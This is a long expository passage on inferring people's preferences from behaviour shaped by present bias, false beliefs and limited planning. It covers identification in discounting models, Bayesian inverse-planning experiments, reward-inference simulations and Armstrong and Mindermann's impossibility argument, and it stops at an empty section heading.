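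In Abbring and colleagues' three-period example, two such restrictions determine b and γ uniquely, provided the future values differ between the states. In longer problems, the equations are polynomials and can have several solutions. With an infinite horizon and J states, two restrictions can leave as many as J² pairs of b and γ, each with its own reward function. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) had found a similar problem for exponential discounting, where a single restriction narrows γ to a finite set that may contain more than one value.

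A more serious difficulty is that, as Abbring and colleagues find, data of realistic size can estimate the product bγ precisely but not b and γ separately. A person with b = 0.75 and γ = 0.95 gives almost the same weight to the next step as a person with b = 0.8 and γ = 0.89, and the second person's weight on the step after that is only about 6% lower. But correcting for present bias means using the long-run view, which depends on γ alone. In that view, a reward ten steps away is worth 60% of its full value to the first person and 31% to the second.

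Abbring and colleagues apply their own approach to margarine purchases. Shoppers tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so a far-sighted shopper would consider what a brand is likely to cost in future before getting used to it. The current price of a rival brand may help her predict future prices, but it doesn't change how much she enjoys the brand she buys today, which makes it a natural excluded variable. Abbring and colleagues have withheld their estimates of present bias because the data are proprietary. An earlier analysis of the same purchases, which assumed exponential discounting, put the weekly discount factor, γ, at 0.41. At that rate, a pound in eight weeks' time would be worth less than a tenth of a penny today. People probably just don't think much about the future price of margarine, but the model has no parameter for inattention, so inattention lowers the estimate of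 γ.

Other kinds of variation can also identify how a person discounts the future. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that changes in choices over time can identify b, γ and the rewards for sophisticated agents with a finite horizon. This requires a limit on how the rewards themselves change as the deadline approaches, because changing rewards could otherwise explain the changing choices just as well. Rawat and Rust cite a result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors. Abbring and colleagues report that earlier work identified the discount function without assuming a formula for it, in problems where one action ends the decision process.

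### Mammograms and an identification claim that failed

Abbring and colleagues' method depends on the assumption that people foresee their own present bias, and does not extend easily to naive agents, who don't foresee it. Fang and Wang (2010) had tried to allow for naivety in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Hyperbolic Discounting*. They studied women's decisions about having a mammogram, a preventive test with an immediate burden and a distant benefit, and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety.

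Their model has as many unknown rewards as equations, plus three more unknowns: a woman's actual b, the b she expects to have in future, and γ. Fang and Wang argued that exclusion restrictions would generically identify all of these, meaning for all possible data except a set of measure zero. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019), Abbring and Daljord showed that this claim could be true even if the parameters were never identified, because all the data the model can actually produce might lie inside the excluded set. They also found that the proof was incorrect and incomplete.

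The mammogram estimates may still be right even though the proof failed, and Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified after all. But there is no longer a proof to rule out other combinations of reward and bias, and a good fit to the data cannot rule them out.

### Bed nets in Odisha

For *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025) collected data with the identification problem in mind. They studied households in malarial areas of rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets through a micro-credit scheme. The nets need regular re-treatment to stay effective, so each household faced a series of decisions. Respondents said that malaria was costly and that the nets worked, yet nearly half the households bought none.

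The researchers asked respondents what they expected to happen, and used the answers as the variable that affects the future but not the present reward. They also asked questions designed to reveal time preferences, and treated the answers as imperfect signals of whether a household was consistent, naive or sophisticated. The second step assumes that these answers add no information about the household's choices once its type and circumstances are known. This assumption could fail if, for instance, people who found the questions confusing also found the loan terms confusing.

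Under these assumptions, a three-period model identifies the share and rewards of each type, as well as b and γ for sophisticated households. For naive households, the data give only a range of values for b and γ without further assumptions.

| Type of household | Approximate share | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One third | 1 (by definition) |
| Naive | One half | 0.06 |
| Sophisticated | One sixth | 0.16 |

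These values of b are far below the average of 0.75 that Cheung and colleagues found for rewards other than money. If γ is close to 1, a naive household would spend 1 today only if the later benefit were at least 17, and a sophisticated household only if it were more than 6. Poor households facing a real purchase may differ from participants in experiments, and the credit scheme makes a lack of cash a less likely explanation. Even so, some of the measured present bias is probably something else.

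The model assumes that the unobserved parts of a household's circumstances change independently from one period to the next. A lasting reason not to buy, such as a long-running debt, could therefore look like indifference to the future. Mahajan and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the types have different rewards. When they make the rewards the same for all types, the estimated bias becomes even stronger, so the estimate of b depends on how much the rewards are allowed to vary between types.

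Mahajan and colleagues also use the estimates to judge the households' welfare. They calculate that present bias led the median household to buy and re-treat too few nets, at an extra expected cost from malaria of about four times the price of a net. This figure leaves future costs undiscounted, much as the long-run view does. Under the households' own present-biased weights, the cost of malaria is often low compared with the price of a net, so not buying one makes sense. If b is higher than estimated and some households had a good reason not to buy, present bias accounts for less of the extra cost.

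### What choosing a commitment reveals

Because exclusion restrictions separate b from γ so poorly, Abbring and colleagues suggest building the analysis around preference reversals instead. A person who pays to restrict her own future options, with no immediate reward for doing so, seems to anticipate a reversal. The binding choice in the gym example suggests how informative such decisions could be. Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used such choices to identify this kind of model.

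In the bed-net study, households could choose a standard contract, which let them buy re-treatments later, or a commitment contract, which included two re-treatments from the start. Naive households were more likely than sophisticated ones to choose the commitment contract. This is a reason to be cautious about the assumption, common among economists, that only sophisticated people want commitments. Naive households may have chosen the commitment contract because they expected to buy the re-treatments anyway.

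Mahajan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which few of the people who chose a commitment contract complied with it. The experimenters attributed this to partial naivety, meaning that people knew they would be tempted but underestimated how much. An observer who took every commitment as proof of full sophistication would assume that those who failed to comply had foreseen it, and would have to infer that they valued the contract for some other reason.

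## Inference when the kind of bias is known

An observer who knows what kind of bias a person has can build it into the behavioural model, then infer the strength of the bias and the person's rewards together. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, with short walks to lunch as the observed behaviour.

### Two routes to lunch

A diner can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two identical branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is near her starting point. The other is slightly further away, beside the direct route to the café. Each meal gives one reward immediately and another a step later, so the model can represent tempting food that she later regrets eating.

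Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to a diner at first and −7 a step later, while a café meal is worth 10 with no later effect. Her discount function is 1/(1 + t), where t counts steps of walking. After three steps on the direct route, she reaches a junction where she can turn off to the far doughnut shop.

| Destination | Value at the start | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Near doughnut shop | 10/4 − 7/5 = 1.1 | not available |
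| Far doughnut shop | 10/5 − 7/6 ≈ 0.83 | 10/2 − 7/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| Café, direct route | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Café, long way round | 10/8 = 1.25 | not available |

A naive diner, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets out for the café and ends up in the far doughnut shop. A consistent diner would not take this walk, because she would go to the near shop if she wanted a doughnut and to the café if she didn't. A sophisticated diner, Beth, knows that she would give in at the junction. The direct route is therefore worth only 0.83 to her, so she takes the long way round.

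Evans and colleagues describe both women with the same pair of equations. These include a delay d, which is how many steps from now an action would take place:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

The first equation is the Boltzmann formula, where C is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The second gives the action's expected utility, which is its own reward U discounted for the delay, plus the expected utility of the next action a′ in the next state s′. The constant k sets how steeply she discounts, and k = 0 means she doesn't discount.

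Each equation depends on the other, because the value of a step depends on what the diner expects to do after it. Naive and sophisticated diners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive diner uses C(s′, d + 1), as if she would still see her options from today's distance. A sophisticated diner uses C(s′, 0), which is how she will see them when she gets there. Planning from the start, Alice imagines the junction at d = 3, where she prefers the café to the doughnut by 1.43 to 0.83. Beth predicts her choice there with d = 0, where she prefers the doughnut by 2.67 to 2.5. Setting d to 0 gives either woman's actual choice in a state.

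The diner may not know which state she is in, for instance whether the noodle shop is open. To allow for false beliefs, the model also gives her a probability distribution p over the possible states. She updates p by Bayes' rule when she observes something relevant, and averages expected utility over p when she chooses.

A complete description of a diner is then θ = (p, U, Y, k, β): her initial beliefs, her utilities, her type, her discount rate and her rationality parameter. The type Y is consistent, naive or sophisticated. The inference has the same form as Ramachandran and Amir's, with more unknowns:

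P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues gave each unknown an independent uniform prior within fixed limits, divided the range of each continuous one into a grid, and calculated the probability of every combination. The calculation is exact for the grid but practical only for small problems.

### What the walks reveal

The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for the café, but not too much more, because she stopped for a doughnut on the way. With the doughnut's rewards fixed as above and no random error in her choices, a café meal must be worth between 7.7 and 10.7.

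That range depends on the discount rate, k. It is 6.7 to 7.9 if k is 0.5, and 8.5 to 13.5 if k is 2. In all three cases, Alice values the café far more than a doughnut, which has a total value of 3. An observer who knows that she is naive but doesn't know k can therefore infer from her walk which meal she prefers, but not by how much.

If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles. Her tastes and beliefs are then correlated in the posterior. The walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about her taste for noodles if she believed the shop was closed. A single best estimate of that taste would leave out this correlation, which is a good reason to report the joint distribution.

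In one case, a diner appears in three episodes. She eats doughnuts in two of them and takes Beth's long route to the café in the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the long route as noise, so its predictions about her later meals are vague. The full model gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that she prefers the café. The long route is strong evidence for this preference because a doughnut lover has little reason to take it, whereas someone who prefers the café may well give in when she passes a doughnut shop.

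Even so, 0.59 is weak evidence. If the odds started out even, observing three meals raised them to about 1.4 to 1. The figure also rises as the observer's prior gives less probability to very noisy choices.

Allowing for discounting can also change the estimated size of a reward. In slides on this work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper, due in eight days, and then puts it off for the remaining seven. Commenting lowers her utility by 1, once, and earns a reward R on each remaining day. An unkept promise lowers her utility slightly each day, so a consistent person would either do the work promptly or never promise. An observer who assumes consistency has to infer a low R and a lot of noise. An observer who allows for naive discounting also infers a low R, but not as low.

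A consistent person who doesn't discount would do the work if R were above about 1/6. A naive person with the discount function 1/(1 + t) promises immediately and then procrastinates if R is between 0.5 and 1. She may therefore care about her friend several times as much as an observer would infer by assuming she was consistent.

### Asking onlookers

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were reasonable by asking people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen the diner go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, all of them common answers in a pilot study. Both groups rated a wish for variety, along with alternatives such as a liking for doughnuts or for long walks. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice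 and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

The second experiment gave people no earlier episodes and no assurance that the diner was well informed. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's behavior and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and translated them into statements about θ to compare them with the model. For example, they translated "She didn't know the near shop was open" as the diner assigning a probability below 0.15 to the shop being open.

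The model and the people agreed on the top three categories, but this is a lenient test because the only remaining category was "other". More impressively, both ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences. Temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. If an observer thinks a café meal could be worth anything from 0 to 20, only about 15% of that range would send a naive diner with k = 1 on Alice's walk.

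In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged which food the diner preferred. The café was chosen by 54%, compared with the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. (If each person gave a single answer, the 95% margin would be nearer 14.) The percentage of people choosing the café also doesn't measure how confident they were. A 54% share could come from a 27 to 23 split among people who are all certain, or from a group in which everyone leans slightly towards the café.

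Evans and colleagues justify using onlookers as the standard by arguing that people are experts at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. This seems reasonable up to a point, since people who were very bad at it would struggle to buy a present or cook for guests. But the diners were invented, so they had no true preferences for onlookers to identify. The experiments therefore test whether the model explains behaviour as people do, including any mistakes that people share. If onlookers are too quick to see temptation whenever someone eats a doughnut, a model that matches them will be too. For example, many people would call the man who abandons his accounts on Friday weak-willed, even though he is glad he went out.

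The experiments count against the simplest alternative, that a person values most whatever she chooses most often. Evans and colleagues want systems that can help where people's own choices are far from optimal, so they list finding a replacement for human judgement as a priority. Onlookers are also likely to be least reliable in those cases.

### Simulated people whose rewards are known

Inferred rewards can't be checked against a real person's true rewards, because nobody has a list of them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who asked people for their reward functions would need to know which biases affected the answers. These researchers simulated biased people instead, so that they knew the true rewards in advance.

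Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a rational person:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

One solves the equation by starting with a guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values settle. Chan and colleagues produce biases by changing one part of this update at a time.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
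|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Random error (Boltzmann) |
| Transition probabilities P | Raise them to a power n and rescale | Illusion of control if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities P | Give more weight to good or to bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward R | Compress large values and magnify losses | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
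| Sum of present and future | Replace it with a maximum | Caring only about the best moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after h updates, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The hyperbolic version divides R + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′), so each state's value is a fixed function of the reward and the next state's value. Evans and colleagues' model uses a different hyperbolic version. With k = 0.001, $110 tomorrow is worth about $99, so the person takes $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $110 is worth about $24.9 and the $100 about $25.0, so she still prefers the $100. As long as k times every reward is below 1, she never reverses a plan. Of the three kinds of short-sightedness, only stopping after h updates can make someone reverse a plan, because she always looks h steps ahead from her current position.

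Chan and colleagues' first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the simulated person was biased and saw 3, 15 or 30 of her choices. The inference was scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better.

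They found that, with enough data, every kind of bias except the distorted rewards had at least one setting at which inference was better than for a rational person. They had expected inference to be easiest for rational people. After 30 choices, inference was best for strong optimism, followed by a setting listed under the illusion of control and then by Boltzmann choice with β = 10. The setting listed under the illusion of control, n = 0.1, represents the opposite of that bias, a person who thinks that all possible outcomes of an action are almost equally likely. These comparisons used the most informative setting for each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

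### Why a bias can be informative

Behaviour is informative about rewards to the extent that different rewards would have produced different behaviour. Chan and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the reward function R and the policy π:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

The entropy H measures uncertainty and equals ln n when there are n equally likely candidates. H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before she knows the policy, and H(R | π) is her uncertainty afterwards. With the right behavioural model, H(R | π) is also her average log loss, so mutual information limits how much any method can learn.

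Short-sightedness can make a person's behavior more informative about her rewards, as an example on a small grid of ice shows. Two cells have rewards between 0 and 4, falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and a fifth of all moves slip sideways. Suppose the far cell's reward is 4 and the near cell's is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A rational person walks round the hole to the far cell in both cases, so her route provides no information about the near cell's reward. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near cell if its reward is 1 but not if it is 0, so her route provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

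Optimism can similarly help reveal a person's preferences. A rational person near a hole backs away regardless of which of the two cells is better, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers, so her move shows which one that is.

Short-sightedness can also destroy information. While the far cell is beyond the planning horizon, the short-sighted person's route doesn't depend on the far cell's value. The smoker who looks one day ahead is an extreme case. In the two-state version, even an observer who knows her exact horizon learns nothing from her choices about whether she wants to quit.

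Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap in favour of irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily large. One proof uses a contrived person who follows a different policy for every possible reward function, so her policy identifies her reward function. The other uses a choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of some positive whole number. An observer can infer the number from a Boltzmann-rational person's rate of mistakes, just as the value of a free day could be inferred from the smoker's. This assumes that the observer knows her policy exactly. With β = 1 and a reward of 10, she makes a mistake about once in 22,000 choices, so an observer would need to see a great many choices to tell 10 from 11.

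The third environment was a simulated motorway, where a driver had to merge between two slower cars. The four candidate reward functions differed in how much she cared about keeping to her target speed. Chan and colleagues compared drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer again knew the horizon.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
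| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

An observer with no information would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, over four equally likely candidates, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged in the same way whatever her reward function. The short-sighted drivers also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared enough, they left the road to overtake. The figures are almost exactly what we would expect if a horizon of 3 split the four candidates into two pairs and a horizon of 5 separated one candidate from the other three.

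A second method, which estimated a single best reward function, also did better with the short-sighted drivers, although Chan and colleagues helped it by starting its search at the true reward function.

### Reading the same behaviour as random error

All of those gains require the right model. When Chan and colleagues analysed the same biased behaviour as if it were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the inference worsened by far more than it varied from one bias to another. Its log loss could exceed that of ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior, which for a uniform prior is ln 64, or 4.16, in the random problems and 1.39 in the driving task.

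An observer that becomes confident in a false conclusion does worse than one that keeps its prior. For the smoker whose habit governs half of her dependent days, the Boltzmann observer's log loss after 100 choices is about 27, compared with 0.69 for assigning equal probability to the two candidates.

A roughly correct model often avoided most of this damage. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still led to much better inference than the Boltzmann model in many cases. So did assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness (a low γ for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse). Either mistaken model still explains the person's neglect of distant rewards by her planning instead of her tastes. These results don't show how far a nearly correct model can mislead in general.

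Chan and colleagues conclude that irrationality is good for reward inference, since it is probably easier to learn how people are biased than to make them rational. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That could work because a demonstrator can choose a planning horizon and announce it. It is less reassuring for ordinary life, where people don't announce their biases and misreading them has serious consequences.

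### False beliefs about how things work

A person may know where she is but misjudge what her actions do, like a driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as choosing almost optimally given the transition probabilities she believes in. They first estimate those beliefs from tasks where they know her goal, then hold the estimates fixed and infer her rewards in new tasks.

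A single practice task is not enough to infer what a person believes her actions do. If she is trying to reach one target, any behaviour fits the theory that she thinks every action leads straight to it. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain her behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs to mix-ups between real actions, such as thinking that the left button moves her to the right.

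In a simulated grid, ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, but the two-step method recovered them accurately. A third method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues note that learning people's beliefs is usually too difficult in practice when the rewards are unknown.

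They then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistance program used this inferred belief to work out where the player was trying to go, then chose the action that would actually take the craft there. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

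This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believe about the physics. Slow reactions could produce the same pattern as a belief in slow physics. Reddy and colleagues also accept that players may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

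### Limited planning and attention

Chess players make mistakes mostly because they cannot search far enough, and they make more of them in complicated positions. In a Boltzmann model with one β, the probability of an error depends only on how much value it loses, not on how hard the loss is to see. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead assumes that a person runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops early. Its method infers the stopping point, or budget, together with the person's goals.

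Their model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real. But the chess result doesn't test whether the method can recover an unknown goal, because the aim of chess is already known.

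Someone with limited capacity to plan may also plan a little, act, and then plan some more. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) includes this in its model of behaviour, so that even a failed plan can reveal a goal. For instance, if a woman walks up to a locked door and only then turns back for the key, an observer can infer that she wants something behind the door, rather than treating the first trip as noise.

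Another way to save effort is to imagine a few possible outcomes instead of weighing them all. In the slides, Evans and colleagues consider a hiker who chooses a spectacular peak with a small risk of disaster over a safer, duller one. If the risk is 1% and he plans by imagining ten outcomes, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes the disaster, in which case he will climb however much he fears it. An observer who assumes that he weighed the risk properly has to conclude that he values the view enough to justify the risk.

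Limited information can even produce the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Matějka and McKay in which a person first decides how much to learn about her options, with an entropy-based penalty for learning more, and then chooses the best option given what she has learned. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula even though she makes the best use of her information. The result covers only single decisions, and extending it to sequences of decisions would mean tracking what she learns along the way.

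*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies biases in attention. In its model, a driver picks out a few objects on the road and plans as if the rest did not exist. She favours sets of objects that lead to good plans and sets that are small, but her habits of attention also affect which objects she picks. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. The observer knows the driver's rewards and tries to infer these habits.

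Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid, with habits of noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Their method recovered the habits for ice and cones well but the habit for parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so almost every driver attends to parked cars when they matter, whatever her habits, and her behaviour reveals little about that habit. In a more realistic simulator with 10 road scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover three other habits reliably.

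They also gave the behaviour of a driver who ignored ice to an ordinary IRL method. They supplied her true rewards and let the method add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and fit γ and the amount of noise. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided the second.

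This need not happen with every reward function, since an unrestricted reward function can reproduce any Boltzmann-like policy in a single environment. But these drivers decide at the start of a journey what to attend to and stick to that choice, so their later actions depend on more than the current state, and no stationary policy can fully capture that dependence, whatever the rewards.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models inattention during demonstrations with a separate rationality parameter, β, for each feature of the reward. If a person teaching a robot to carry a cup pays no attention to how close it passes to a laptop, the β for that feature is low, and her movements are weak evidence of whether she cares about that distance. The robot can then ask for a second demonstration in which she attends to the laptop. The inference uses different βs for the two demonstrations but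 the same reward function, because only her attention has changed.

### The bias has to be on the list, and separable from the reward

Each of these methods searches a family of behavioural models specified in advance. If the person's real bias is outside the family, the method will explain her behaviour using a model inside it. Evans and colleagues' model of a diner does not include a desire for variety, although they offered that explanation to their human judges. If someone alternates between doughnuts and the café because she enjoys the change, the method can only classify her as noisy, tempted or misinformed. Observing more meals would not correct this, because each model's posterior probability is relative to the other models in the family.

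Including the right bias in the model family is not enough to identify the reward function if a different bias and reward function together predict the same behaviour. A diner who walks past the near doughnut shop to the far one may not know that the near one is open, or she may prefer the far one. Evans and colleagues' family includes both explanations, and observing the same walk repeatedly will not distinguish them if a mistaken diner would never learn that the near shop is open. The relative probability of the two explanations then remains the same as in the prior.

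Most of the successes above avoided this second problem by fixing either the bias or the rewards in advance. Chan and colleagues gave the observer the bias and had it infer the rewards, while Banerjee and colleagues did the reverse. Reddy and colleagues needed practice tasks with known rewards before they could infer unknown ones. Evans and colleagues estimated the bias and the rewards together, but with only a handful of restaurants and a prior that excluded most of the ways a person might plan.

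## When nothing is assumed about how the person plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who doesn't assume a family of biases in advance cannot determine both the behavioural model and the reward function from data, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations, the usual remedy when data leave too many possibilities open, doesn't solve the problem.

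### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

The observer in their set-up knows the environment and the person's whole policy, π, so further watching would teach her nothing. She looks for a pair (p, R) of a behavioural model and a reward function that reproduces the policy, so that p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Policies are deterministic, but the set-up can allow for memory by including the person's history in the state, and can imitate noise with pseudo-random choices.

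Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, some behavioural model turns the reward function into π. To prove this, let p be the model that returns π whatever the reward function is. This model describes a person who would act the same way no matter what she wanted. It is absurd as psychology, but an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan has no grounds for rejecting it.

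Bayes' rule doesn't help. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over behavioural models,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over models. Suppose a smoker is either dependent or free and can smoke or abstain in both states, which makes four possible policies. If the observer considers a finite list of reward functions and gives every conceivable behavioural model the same probability, then exactly a quarter of the models turn any given reward function into the smoker's actual policy. The likelihood is 1/4 for every candidate, so the observer ends up with the probabilities she started with.

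Watching the person in more environments removes some of the ambiguity about optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, but not the ambiguity that arises when nothing is assumed about how the person plans. The observer can treat the behaviour in all the environments as one large policy, with the environment as part of the state, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy. If the smoker moves to an environment where abstaining never ends her dependence, and she behaves differently there, a model that returns whatever she does will return the new behaviour too, so it still fits every reward function.

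### Half of the worst possible loss

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no plan is fairly safe under every possible reward function, so an assistant that doesn't know the reward function has no such plan to choose. They use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals. If G is the largest regret that any plan can have under any reward function, every plan has a regret of at least G/2 under some reward function.

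This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. If the largest possible regret under R is G, any plan's regrets under R and −R add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more. Suppose the smoker starts out dependent, γ is 0.5, and R assigns −1 to each day with a cigarette and 1 to each day without one. Always smoking then gives her −2 and never smoking gives her 2, so G is 4. Whatever the assistant does, including leaving her alone, her regret is at least 2 under at least one of R and −R.

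The theorem concerns the worst case and gives no reason to think the most damaging reward functions are likely. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of a draft of the paper. One reviewer thought this part of the paper added little to Everitt and colleagues' result and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

### Why simplicity usually helps

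The original no-free-lunch theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects as absurd their assumption that all observations are equally likely in the real world, where people constantly and successfully rely on a bias towards simplicity. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler problems are more probable, some algorithms do better than others, though perhaps only slightly.

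Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. The corresponding prior halves an object's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

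Such a prior could be very good at predicting what the smoker will do next, but this would not help the observer choose between the pairs that fit her policy, because they all make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who believed in the angels would still get every prediction right. An assistant with the wrong pair would also predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly, but it would work towards the wrong goal.

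### Four wrong explanations of one smoker

Suppose the smoker smokes when dependent and would abstain if free. Smoking makes her dependent the next day and abstaining makes her free. A cigarette is worth 0.2 to her, a day of withdrawal 0 and a free day 1. She plans well, but wrongly believes that abstaining would never end her dependence. Since she never tries it, she never finds out. This false belief and these rewards are the intended pair.

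Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit the same behaviour:

- The indifferent model returns her actual policy whatever the reward function is, and they pair it with a reward of 0 everywhere.
- The greedy model picks the action with the largest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy model picks the action with the smallest immediate reward, and they pair it with the greedy pair's rewards multiplied by −1.

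They also reverse the intended pair by multiplying her true rewards by −1 and having the behavioural model undo the change before it plans.

| State | Action | Intended | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy | Intended, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Smoke (her choice) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Dependent | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free | Smoke | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
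| Free | Abstain (her choice) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

An assistant that knew the intended rewards would help her quit for good, which is worth a total of 1 to her if γ is 0.5. With the greedy pair's rewards, it would conclude that she was already acting correctly and keep her supplied with cigarettes, for a total of 0.4. With either set of reversed rewards, it would have her abstain when dependent and smoke when free, putting her through withdrawal every other day, for a total of about 0.13, the lowest any plan could give her. The indifferent pair's rewards would give it no reason to prefer one plan over another.

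### Why the wrong pairs are so short

Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits the smoker's policy is N bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the model to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy, and another short instruction turns that into a program for a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the second instruction is to ignore the reward function and follow the policy. For the greedy pair, it is to assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy would choose and 0 to the others, then pick the action with the largest reward. Each degenerate pair therefore needs at most a few bits more than N. The intended pair needs at least N bits, so it can be at most those few bits shorter than either degenerate pair.

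Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs. Reversed pairs cause more problems for an observer's calculations than the degenerate pairs do. If she gives every pair and its reversal the same probability, their rewards cancel, and every plan has an expected reward of zero.

The number of extra bits depends on the programming language. A contrived language could represent the intended pair by a single digit and make all the others extremely long. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if the operations that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add no more than c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair and the reversed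 pair is within c bits of the original. They rely on intuition for how small c should be, and describe the broader claims as semi-formal. The reviewer who preferred the simplicity argument had asked for an upper limit on a similar constant in the draft, but expected the central claim to survive.

A minus sign or a search for the largest number probably takes few symbols in any sensible language, so c is small. But even a small c allows large differences in probability, since 20 bits is a factor of about a million. If the intended pair were five bits shorter than its reversal, it would be 32 times as probable, and an assistant that averaged the two reward functions would still pursue the right plan. To show that an observer who favors simplicity will reach the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest one.

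### Whether the intended pair is longer than it needs to be

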